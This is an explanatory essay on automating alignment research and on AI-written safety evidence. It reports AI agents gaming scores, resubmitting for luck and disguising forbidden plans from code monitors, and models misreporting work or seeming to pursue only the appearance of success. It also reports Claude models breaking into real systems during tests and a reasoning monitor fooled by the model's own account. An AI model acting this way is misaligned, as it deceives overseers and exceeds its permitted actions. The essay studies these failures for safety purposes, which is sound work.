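This evidence comes mostly from the experience of one person, who often gives models very hard tasks and lets them work alone for a long time. He expected people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming to see less of the problem. He also thought there was about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. He was more pessimistic about work that even experts find hard to judge. He thought models often barely tried on conceptual and writing tasks, which make up a large part of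 alignment research. His own post was written with more AI help than usual.

Greenblatt calls the behaviour misalignment because the models seem to pursue the appearance of success. He doesn't think they are sabotaging the work, and suspects that training rewarded them for impressing graders on tasks that are hard to check. A reply on LessWrong argued that limited ability could be the more serious problem. A model might try its best at a hard alignment problem and still produce a wrong solution that looks right both to people and to the model. Users can often tell when a model is cutting corners, but they would have much more trouble noticing an honest mistake that neither they nor the model can find.

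The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. This suggests the model had the information in those cases but left it out, so a better question or better training could bring it out. Asking wouldn't help if a model hadn't detected that its code was feeding zeros to the learning system. Greenblatt accepts that many of his examples could involve either problem. Both give readers of the finished paper a confident report of something that didn't happen.

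### Ten failures and a fixed score

The strongest results so far come from a project in which the AI system's own report doesn't affect its score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

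| Alignment failure | Behaviour to reduce | What the hidden test used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | False premises and repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Unseen text games |
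| Deception | Saying something it knows is false, under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking whether summaries are consistent |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under a different regulation |
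| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the real goal | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and then trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the result. The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score, but they didn't know the test questions.

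The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

> Share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model goes from 0.40 to 0.70 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, the method has closed 0.30/0.60, or half, of the gap. The program combined these fractions across three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring another.

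For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvements remained when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of a series of simulated conversations, in which another AI system invented new situations to provoke it. Nobody had used those conversations to choose the methods, so they are a better test than the hidden benchmark, which was used to help decide which of the leading methods to report.

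The comparison with people is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents could try again after seeing their scores, and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison, although they write in their summary simply that the human methods "underperform".

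The summary also says that the methods largely preserve general ability. A method failed the check only if a model got clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a model could lose around 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any single drop could be due to chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain why all ten scores fell. The appendix reports the drops clearly, but someone who read only the summary would miss them.

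### Checking for cheating

The agents had several ways to cheat, such as training on material that resembled the test. Before each run, a monitor read the code and rejected banned shortcuts. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's short paper and rejected the method if the paper described something different or left out an essential detail. Agents also had to finalize the paper before they saw any results, so they couldn't change their hypothesis afterwards the way the jailbreak system did.

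After the runs, Chen and colleagues had another monitor scan the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 confirm the suspicious cases. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), sometimes of more than one type:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method and hoped for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
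- In ten cases, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to evade the monitor.
- In eight cases, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Only one of these reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because both the monitor that approved the code and the final check used the same model as the agents, so they may share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

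### What a score can settle

No one could carefully read 1,601 papers, but a program could rank all the methods by testing the trained models. An agent couldn't raise its model's score by writing a more persuasive paper. Someone who doubts a result can train the model again and run the same test. But each reader of a written argument has to find and judge its premises again. A language model can also make the argument more convincing without improving it, as when AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewritten papers that contained no new research.

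A fixed score is only useful if it measures the right thing. The invented "self-model" experiment also had a fixed score, since anyone could count the "yes" answers and get 70%, but it lacked a reason to think those answers measured self-awareness. Chen and colleagues started from published benchmarks and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate before accepting it. This still takes human judgement, but people can judge a benchmark once and then use it on hundreds of methods.

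Keeping the test separate gets harder when the models are more capable. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But this time the simulated conversations were the target, so they couldn't serve as an independent test.

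Some alignment problems have no benchmark because nobody has seen the failure yet or because experts can't agree on what success would look like. Even for the ten failures here, the score covers only the models tested. The target model for deception had about two billion parameters, and the larger one was 4.5 times that size. Researchers need an argument to establish whether the same method would work on a far more capable system that had its own reasons to deceive.

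## How do the forums where alignment research appears treat AI-written text?

LessWrong and the EA Forum both let people publish AI-written text as long as readers can tell that AI wrote it. LessWrong requires authors to mark it and automatically rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text. The EA Forum runs a detector and adds the label itself. On both sites, an author can take a claim from a language model, put it in their own words and publish it without a label, even if no one has checked it.

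### The rules in 2026

LessWrong published its current policy on AI-written text in *New LessWrong Editor!*, a post about the site's new writing software. Text counts as "LLM output" if a language model wrote or substantially edited it, even if a person then revised it. Authors must put such text in a block that shows the model's name. They don't need a block for code, text that a model only lightly edited, or facts and arguments that a model helped them find but that they wrote up themselves.

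Under this definition, the probe abstract with corrected grammar would presumably need no block. The smoother version that added "reliably" would need one, and so would the draft from bullet points. Even if a model had designed the probe and run all 50 trials, the researcher could describe the experiment in their own words without any label.

The boundary between light and substantial editing is loose. The policy's entire footnote on "substantially" is "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, one of LessWrong's administrators, puts the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

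Two EA Forum moderators, Tremlett and Francis (2026), set out the forum's rules in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*. Since 3 July, the forum has scanned every new post with the detector Pangram and put it in one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands so that the labels wouldn't depend on Pangram's exact scores, and they expect some posts with a little AI text to go unlabelled.

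| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who marks AI text | The author | The forum's software |
| What the mark covers | Each AI-written passage | The whole post |
| AI text that the author hasn't marked | Automatic rejection if the detector's score is too high | A label |
| Posts that are mostly AI text | Moderators are unlikely to approve one from a new user | Moderators move poor ones off the front page |
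| How an author can object | Message the moderators | Email the moderators or report their own post |

LessWrong also kept an exception from 2025 that lets an AI agent post without a human partner if it has little-known information and believes that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. The exception applies even if somebody wants the information kept secret.

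### What the earlier rules failed to do

In a 2025 rule, LessWrong told authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. It also told them to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

Moderators can see a post's style but not how long its author spent or what they verified, so in practice the rule became a ban on AI writing. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. The 2026 policy therefore permits AI text in blocks but applies the automatic check to established users too, with a lower threshold for rejection.

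The EA Forum first tried limiting how often users can post. Sarah Cheng wrote that the moderators had adopted LessWrong's automatic limits partly because more newcomers were posting a lot of low-quality AI text. The limits mainly affect users with low karma, a score based on other users' votes.

On 7 May 2026, the forum began requiring authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. Tremlett said this was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft. The requirement lasted eight weeks. Some people disclosed too much, including authors who had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort AI text under a statement that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. A careless author can make such a statement as easily as a careful one, and the identical disclosures in 95 ICLR papers have the same weakness. The moderators had been using Pangram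 to settle doubtful cases and thought it "remarkably accurate", so they used it to assign the labels.

Tremlett and Francis considered simpler rules. A ban would exclude people who find that AI helps them get their ideas across, and some readers don't mind AI text. With no rule, readers would waste time on posts that look good but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, because they would discover this and vote the post down only after reading it.

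### What a reader infers from a signed statement

LessWrong's moderators had a more philosophical reason for their policy, drawing on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user TsviBT. Testimony here means a statement that someone presents as their own belief or experience and can be questioned about.

The essay begins with an objection. If two people publish identical words, a reader gets the same text from both, so why should it matter how each of them produced it? TsviBT's answer goes roughly like this:

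1. Readers can't easily verify most of what they read. They have to take expert opinions, obscure observations and accounts of someone's own thinking largely on trust.
2. Trusting a sincere statement is reasonable because the speaker implies more than the words themselves. They imply that they believe the claim, that they came to believe it in a way that usually leads to the truth, and that they can explain it if asked.
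3. The speaker also stakes some reputation. Readers remember who was right about which subjects, and rely on that record when they are short of time.
4. If a language model wrote the sentence, the person publishing it may never have held the belief or gone through any reasoning that supports it. A reader who infers these things will be wrong about the author, even if the sentence happens to be true.
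5. People therefore shouldn't publish AI text as though someone had written it.

Questions matter in this argument because the answers are evidence about the claim. If a reader asks the researcher with the probe why they worry that it is detecting prompt length, a researcher who really has this worry can say which results made them suspicious and what other explanations they considered, while one whose language model supplied the sentence may have nothing to add.

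Questions can also reveal that two seemingly independent sources relied on the same third source. TsviBT imagines Bob and Carol each accusing Alice of dishonesty, when both are relying on what Eve told them. Similarly, two forum posts might report that probes fail on larger models, and a reader would reasonably find them more convincing than one. If both authors took the claim from a chatbot, the reader has learned much less than it seemed.

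In the comments on NickLaing's EA Forum poll *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (2026), one participant used dictation and Claude to write that AI is "just an efficiency tool" and that authors must own every word they publish. NickLaing asked whether they fully believed the part about efficiency. The participant replied, this time without AI, that there were other aspects and that they had been "wrong and influenced by Claude". They had accepted responsibility for every word and still published something they didn't quite believe. The question prompted this correction, but NickLaing might not have asked it if the participant hadn't disclosed using Claude.

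How much this matters depends on the claim. A commenter on the essay compared two imaginary posts. One gives a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, that anyone can easily check. The other collects veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses in Vietnam. If a language model had produced both, the accounts would be worthless but the counterexample would keep its value. An alignment result with public code is closer to the counterexample, while "we looked for signs of sabotage and found none" is closer to the accounts. Conceptual arguments fall in between, because readers can follow the steps themselves but often have to rely on the writer's judgement for the premises.

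### It is enough that someone else wrote the words

TsviBT also claims that, as of 2025, language models lacked the mental states that matter in communication. Several commenters disagreed, pointing out that models look things up, run code and correct themselves while working on a task. TsviBT replied that the essay was about something deeper, such as how people form new concepts.

LessWrong's moderators avoid this dispute with a weaker argument, which depends only on someone else having produced the text and so applies whether or not language models have minds. People who publish someone else's sentences as their own mislead readers about what they believe. If a reader asks why they are so confident, they may face the embarrassment of admitting that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident.

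The weaker version also applies to human ghostwriters. In the comments on the EA Forum's policy, Dawn Drescher observed that busy senior researchers often talk through their ideas and have a junior colleague write them up, and she saw no reason to treat AI differently. A commenter on TsviBT's essay objected to human ghostwriting too, but thought it had never been a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than a language model.

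The moderators' version is easier to defend, but it is incomplete. Researchers regularly sign papers containing sentences a co-author wrote, and readers hold them responsible for those sentences. If an author can adopt a colleague's sentence by checking it and agreeing with it, they should be able to adopt a language model's sentence the same way. The moderators' main reply is that people are bad at telling whether they have really checked a sentence and agree with it.

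### Neel Nanda's four posts

This disagreement came up almost immediately. Neel Nanda, who researches interpretability (how AI models work internally), often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing and instructions to preserve his voice, then edits the result. He read the new rules as requiring a label on several of his widely read posts, including one on how to become an interpretability researcher. He thought readers would take the label to mean the posts were slop they should ignore, and said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere.

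Nanda suggested that authors choose a tag showing how much AI had contributed. A moderator answered that this would defeat the purpose, because LessWrong posts are full of remarks like "I was surprised by X", and a reader of a half-AI post couldn't tell which surprises were real. Nanda then offered a statement that he stood by the post as much as if he had written it himself, and said he would cut any false testimony. The moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, because many newcomers put similar statements on slop and even users with high karma got it wrong too often.

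In the end, the moderators decided that Nanda's posts were fine. Habryka said he hadn't thought about transcription when considering the policy, and that authors could publish dictated text without a block if the later editing was light. Another moderator said the detector wouldn't have flagged any of the four posts, which all scored 0.0.

That score of zero could mean that most of the words are Nanda's, as he says, or that Gemini imitates him well. He asks the model to imitate his writing, and Pangram missed a quarter of scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test. His account of how he works is better evidence than the score, but the moderators had just explained why they don't accept such accounts from everyone. They offered to check heavily edited posts before publication if the author asks. An established researcher will probably find it easier to ask, and to be believed, than someone writing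 their first post.

Another user's experience supports the moderators' caution. This user also dictated drafts and had Claude clean them up, and was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts. They were confident in the result, telling the moderators that it was no worse than their normal writing and that Claude hadn't added or dropped any points. When they reread the text as a stranger would, they found it "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence. They mostly blamed their dictation, which had left out explanations readers would need, rather than Claude.

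### How authors and readers respond to labels

There is little data on how well either system works. Shortly before LessWrong changed its rules, a user went through its public list of rejected posts and found about 12 that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing over six months. Software had made the great majority of such rejections. The new member who wrote *a letter to the editor* looked at a similar list to learn the site's rules and was surprised by how many posts had been rejected for this reason. Neither observation shows how many of these decisions were right.

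Neither policy gives a false-positive rate. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram met a limit of 0.5%. LessWrong accepted about 500 posts in February 2026. If all of them were human-written and the detector wrongly flagged 0.5%, the site would wrongly reject two or three posts a month. That rate may not apply to LessWrong, because the site sets its own threshold and has lowered it. Edited text would also cause more disputes than purely human text, since authors and moderators may disagree about whether the edits were light.

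Some LessWrong readers intend to skip the blocks that mark AI-written text, as Nanda feared, and one joked that the blocks would show him whom to ignore. Others didn't notice them. The site sets AI text in a slightly different font, and several people who read the announcement thought that only its first AI-written sentence was in the block. Habryka had made the design subtle because authors would avoid a block that looked like a warning. A more visible block would inform more readers but give authors a stronger reason not to use it.

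The blocks could also get a worse reputation over time. If skilled authors edit AI text until it passes the detector, or get permission to publish it unmarked, the text left in the blocks will be worse on average. Readers will then be right to skip it, which gives other skilled authors more reason to avoid the blocks.

The EA Forum's automatic labels depend less on authors' choices, but authors can still influence them. Anyone who saves a draft can see within seconds which label it will get, and can then reword the post until the label disappears, without checking any of its claims. Some will do this by rewriting the post in their own words, which is what many readers want.

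Labels haven't stopped complaints about AI posts on the EA Forum. One daily reader said that new users were still flooding the forum with these posts, and that he had to open each one to see whether it was labeled because the list of new posts didn't show the label. He wanted the forum to delete them. The head of the forum's team preferred to decide case by case, and gave the example of a good post that two authors had dictated to a language model. The moderators are considering a filter that would let readers hide AI-assisted posts.

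### Whose words, or whose checking?

Brad West, a regular EA Forum user, objected that labels depend on who wrote the text rather than on the quality of the research. He argued that a post restating a language model's mistaken research in the poster's own words gets no label, while a better post, drafted by a model but with every claim carefully checked by a person, does. NickLaing replied that votes could sort good research from bad. He wanted labels because he values talking to people directly, and readers can't otherwise tell whose words they are reading.

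A case like West's first example had already occurred on LessWrong. Its moderators had featured a post on solar storms researched with help from a language model. A user later showed the post to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended featuring it said tentatively that it contained more errors than he would have liked but its main point was still sound. He also thought most complaints about the use of AI were misdirected. The current rules wouldn't require a label on such a post if the author had written the text.

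Whether a person or an AI wrote the text is still a useful proxy for whether the author checked it. An author who writes every sentence has at least had to think about each one, and may notice that they can't explain a step. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on NickLaing's poll, described writing careful replies to posts only to learn that the authors hadn't meant what the AI wrote. Labels can save readers some of that wasted effort, but they can't show whether an experiment measured what its authors think it did, since a person writing without AI can overlook a confound like prompt length just as easily.

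In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the writer Gwern proposes that people must improve AI text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of a model's writing. This rule would allow a well-checked AI draft, but moderators would have to judge whether someone had improved it. LessWrong's 2025 rule also required significant added value, but the moderators ended up policing style.

Another LessWrong user worried that the new rules would lead people doing automated alignment research to take their work elsewhere. Someone might spend months guiding AI agents to a good result, the user argued, and then have to persuade people to read a post that looks like all the other AI posts. A moderator replied that the site restricts only unmarked AI wording, not AI research, and that a human expert could verify a result and write it up. He also thought it more than 80% likely that useful automated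 alignment work would come from AI companies first.

The moderator's reply seems right for now. The strongest example so far, the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found, did come out of a programme at Anthropic, and people wrote up the project. Having an expert write up each result also takes little time while there are few good ones. If agents start producing hundreds, experts won't have time to write them all up, and the forums will need a way to identify results that have passed a test nobody could game, which neither forum's labels record.

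A LessWrong user suggested testing the author's understanding directly. If the detector flags a post, the author would have to pass an AI-run quiz on the post's details. An author could cheat by asking another AI for the answers, though the user thought that most people who post slop mean well and would respect a request not to. For the probe post, the quiz might ask what else could explain finding 41 of 50 passwords. An author who had never thought about prompt length would then have to consider it before the post went up.

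## Could AI-written safety evidence mislead decisions about deploying AI?

AI-written safety evidence could mislead deployment decisions even if nobody intended it to. Readers can ignore a weak forum post, but a company that trusts a wrong safety assessment may release a dangerous model and discover the mistake only afterwards.

The fullest argument that AI-written safety evidence could mislead deployment decisions comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies advanced AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

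Bowkis and colleagues worry about a safety assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside cases where researchers fail to make the next model safe and know it. They also assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage. Their premises are that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks, that AI systems make errors on some of them that reviewers miss, and that people or agents can combine even correct results into a wrong conclusion.

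### Judging what a test measures

A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, but some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, although it is hard to define a bus, people recognise buses reliably, so they can check an AI system's answers. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

In alignment research, a particularly important task of this kind is inferring from a test how dangerous a model is. Nobody can safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers measure something safer and judge how well it predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere. Work that looks routine involves similar judgements. For example, an agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and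 how to interpret what the model did.

Scientists in other fields also make mistakes, but later work can expose them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned this idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on later work to expose their mistakes, because the event that does so might be the release of a misaligned model. This argument is more persuasive for a model that could do irreversible damage than for current models, whose failures developers can often study and correct.

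### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Developers train agents partly by rewarding work that human judges approve of. On tasks that are hard to supervise, judges approve some wrong answers, so training doesn't remove those errors.

Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Training on their feedback then cuts the obvious errors to 10 but leaves all 20 subtle ones.

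| Invented example | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 76 | 24 |
| After training | 30 | 13 | 17 |

The work has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers. But a company that assumed reviewers still caught 76% of errors would conclude from the 13 they found that about four remained, when 17 actually remained.

Bowkis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that AI research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research. This would require a further problem, such as training that turns obvious errors into subtle ones, agents producing more work than reviewers have time to check, or agents making mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

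There is little direct evidence of how many such errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. But people caught that cheating, so the figure shows only that models will produce work that looks successful. They propose a better experiment, in which non-experts review AI work on problems that experts can mark, and researchers count the errors the non-experts missed.

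### Five studies with the same flaw

A company's safety assessment usually combines many pieces of evidence. Suppose five studies each conclude that a model isn't hiding anything, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is tiny:

> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Suppose five studies of a model all use the same probe, and there is a 5% chance that it detects prompt length instead of hidden information. If that flaw would make every study wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is about 5%, which is 5,000 times higher than if each had an independent 10% chance of error. Each study could still have a 10% chance of error overall, so examining them one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. Five more studies with the same probe wouldn't reduce the 5% chance that all the studies are wrong, which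 is not the chance that the model is dangerous.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by one generation of agents that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may make the same mistakes. Human research also has this problem, because reviewers share biases and researchers in one field share methods. An assessment based on the papers goes wrong if assessors treat them as more independent than they are.

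In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to plan or do harm without leaving signs for a monitor. As Zvi points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the report's other claims would fail if this one did. This acknowledgement is useful because readers then know which claim to examine first. Zvi worries that the evidence for the claim comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise as tests.

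Safeguards can also share a flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that one setting disabled both the bioweapon filters and the logging of suspicious messages on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, so nobody noticed for eleven months. It would have been wrong to count the filters and the log as two separate protections. Anthropic's February report didn't cover these platforms, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

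These problems are hard to fix. An agent could pick out a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to track, but the assessment would then depend on which papers it chose. Researchers can map which results depend on which, but only for the connections they know about. AI debate may not be enough either, because it breaks a claim into deductive steps that a judge can check one by one, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other.

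### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith, writing a year earlier, saw many of the same difficulties but was more hopeful. His plan has roughly three steps:

1. Automate the alignment research that people can check with experiments or proofs.
2. Use a huge amount of that research to improve the ways of checking AI work. For example, agents could test whether debates help judges reach the right answer, or study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
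3. Use the improved methods to automate conceptual research more safely.

The agents would only need to match the best human researchers, and people can evaluate work at that level more easily than superhuman work. Carlsmith also expects commercial incentives to help, because a company that wants AI to do biology has to check whether the biology is right, and some of its methods should carry over to alignment. He adds that this help might come too late, and that companies may tolerate more mistakes in fields where less is at stake.

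The training methods found by Anthropic's automated researchers are an encouraging example of Carlsmith's first step. The second step is less certain, because if a debate persuades a judge that an argument about future AI is sound, nobody can check the verdict against a known answer. Carlsmith says how much such methods can achieve is an open question. He thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, though he also finds failure worryingly plausible.

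### Is "slop" a separate danger?

In early 2025 the alignment researcher Abram Demski took up a suggestion by John Wentworth that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe through "slop" than through scheming. In this scenario, a company asks its AI system how to make a much more powerful system safe, gets an answer that looks right, and acts on it. Nobody realises that the answer was wrong until it is too late to prevent the catastrophe.

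Demski found this plausible because models seemed to give convincing answers rather than correct ones whenever the two conflicted. When he asked them for proofs, they often assumed the conclusion. Newer models wrote more convincing proofs, and he took longer to find the holes. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the example is dated. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so progress in mathematics doesn't show that models have improved as much at arguments nobody can test.

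One commenter replied that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well. In their view, it hardly matters whether the AI gives a wrong answer or says "I don't know", because companies will build the more powerful system anyway. The commenter added that human researchers can also convince themselves of bad safety plans without AI's help, and asked why an AI that produces slop about safety would be any better at making AI more powerful.

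Demski answered that people can quickly test whether changes make a system more capable and discard those that don't. Long-term effects, including many that matter for safety, take longer to show, so the same system could be useful for improving capabilities but misleading about long-term effects. He accepted that his argument depends to some extent on "I don't know" being much better than convincing slop, and agreed that it wouldn't be if companies ignored the warning.

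Demski proposed making AI systems better at recognising the limits of their knowledge and sharing the methods with the companies building them. Others objected because they expected this to speed up the development of dangerous AI at least as much as safety research. Demski thought the gain in safety could be worth having less time before dangerous AI arrived, but he called the whole idea conjectural.

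### Facts and emphasis

The writers agree that flawed safety work could cause a disaster even without sabotage. Carlsmith and Bowkis's team disagree somewhat about how well people can judge experimental alignment research. Carlsmith compares it to biology or physics, where people have a good record. Bowkis and colleagues think the experiments also require difficult judgements, and that good performance on tasks people can check is weak evidence about performance on tasks they can't, unless someone can predict how it carries over. Demski and his critic disagree about what companies would do if their own AI system told them it had no solution.

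Other differences are mostly of emphasis. Carlsmith compares automation with the alternatives, such as relying on a few slow human researchers or a long pause in AI development, and finds none of them more comforting. Bowkis and colleagues ask whether an automated assessment would be right, whatever the alternatives. They don't oppose automation, and they end by listing research that could make it more trustworthy.

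Carlsmith's order of work seems sensible on either view, since errors in the first step are the easiest to catch. But he accepts that someone would still have to combine the experimental evidence into an estimate of risk, and Bowkis's argument is strongest for that step. Bowkis shows that an automated assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

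### Doing the research and writing it up

Much of this argument wouldn't apply if people ran the experiments and a language model only worded the reports. An agent couldn't reveal a test through a filename, and a shared model wouldn't introduce the same errors into different teams' data. A sceptical reader could also check the reports against data people had collected.

The wording could still affect the overall assessment. Suppose five teams use the same probe, and each writes in its notes that the probe might be detecting prompt length. Each team then asks a language model to write its report, and the model omits this concern from four of them. Someone who combines the five reports will think that only one team had this problem, because the AI-assisted writing hid a flaw that people had introduced into all five studies. Comparing each report with its team's notes would prevent this.

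People can write entirely in their own words about research that AI carried out, so labels on AI-generated text give very little information about the risk that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

Research and writing are hard to separate in the safety assessment itself, as they are in other conceptual work. A language model that drafts the conclusion and chooses whether to call the risk "low" or "very low" has helped to estimate that risk.

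### What companies disclose about AI help

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through. Some also publish risk reports, which argue that the overall risk is at a particular level. Anthropic's documents disclose several uses of AI in the analysis. But there seems to be no public statement of who or what drafted the prose, so readers can't tell how much of the wording came from a model.

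In its August report, Anthropic said it had used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62, plus a random sample of 30 safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it hadn't flagged would help show how much it missed.

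Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the section on misalignment. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the draft candid and largely faithful but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published the review and called the criticisms fair, but said it hadn't had time to address the first two in more detail.

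Those criticisms were useful, and publishing them was more open than using them to improve the draft without saying so. But a Claude model reviewing claims about Claude models may share their blind spots, so its review shouldn't count as independent evidence that the rest of the section is right.

### The search that missed an incident

A mistake in an AI-run search has already affected what a company told the public. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, then scanned about 141,000 of them. Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to ask whether the company could confirm that these were the only incidents.

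Anthropic (2026) reported in its fuller assessment that the agents had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, the outside evaluator. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the outside review exposed the mistake before METR had examined anything.

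Anthropic also revised its explanation of why Claude attacked real targets. In July it had said that Claude appeared to have done so because it thought they were part of a simulation, as the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. To test this, researchers reran the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that the July report should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about what it believed.

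One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, made a similar mistake in a test. It relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated, so it missed the incident. The July analysis and the monitor were not independent checks, because both relied on the model's own account. The reruns were a better check because they tested what the model did when the evidence changed.

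### One missing answer out of sixteen

The clearest case of an outside review correcting a claim involves a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The report stated that "None of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

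METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at this. Eleven people chose the lowest option, a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR prepared an updated review, expecting Anthropic to make this correction.

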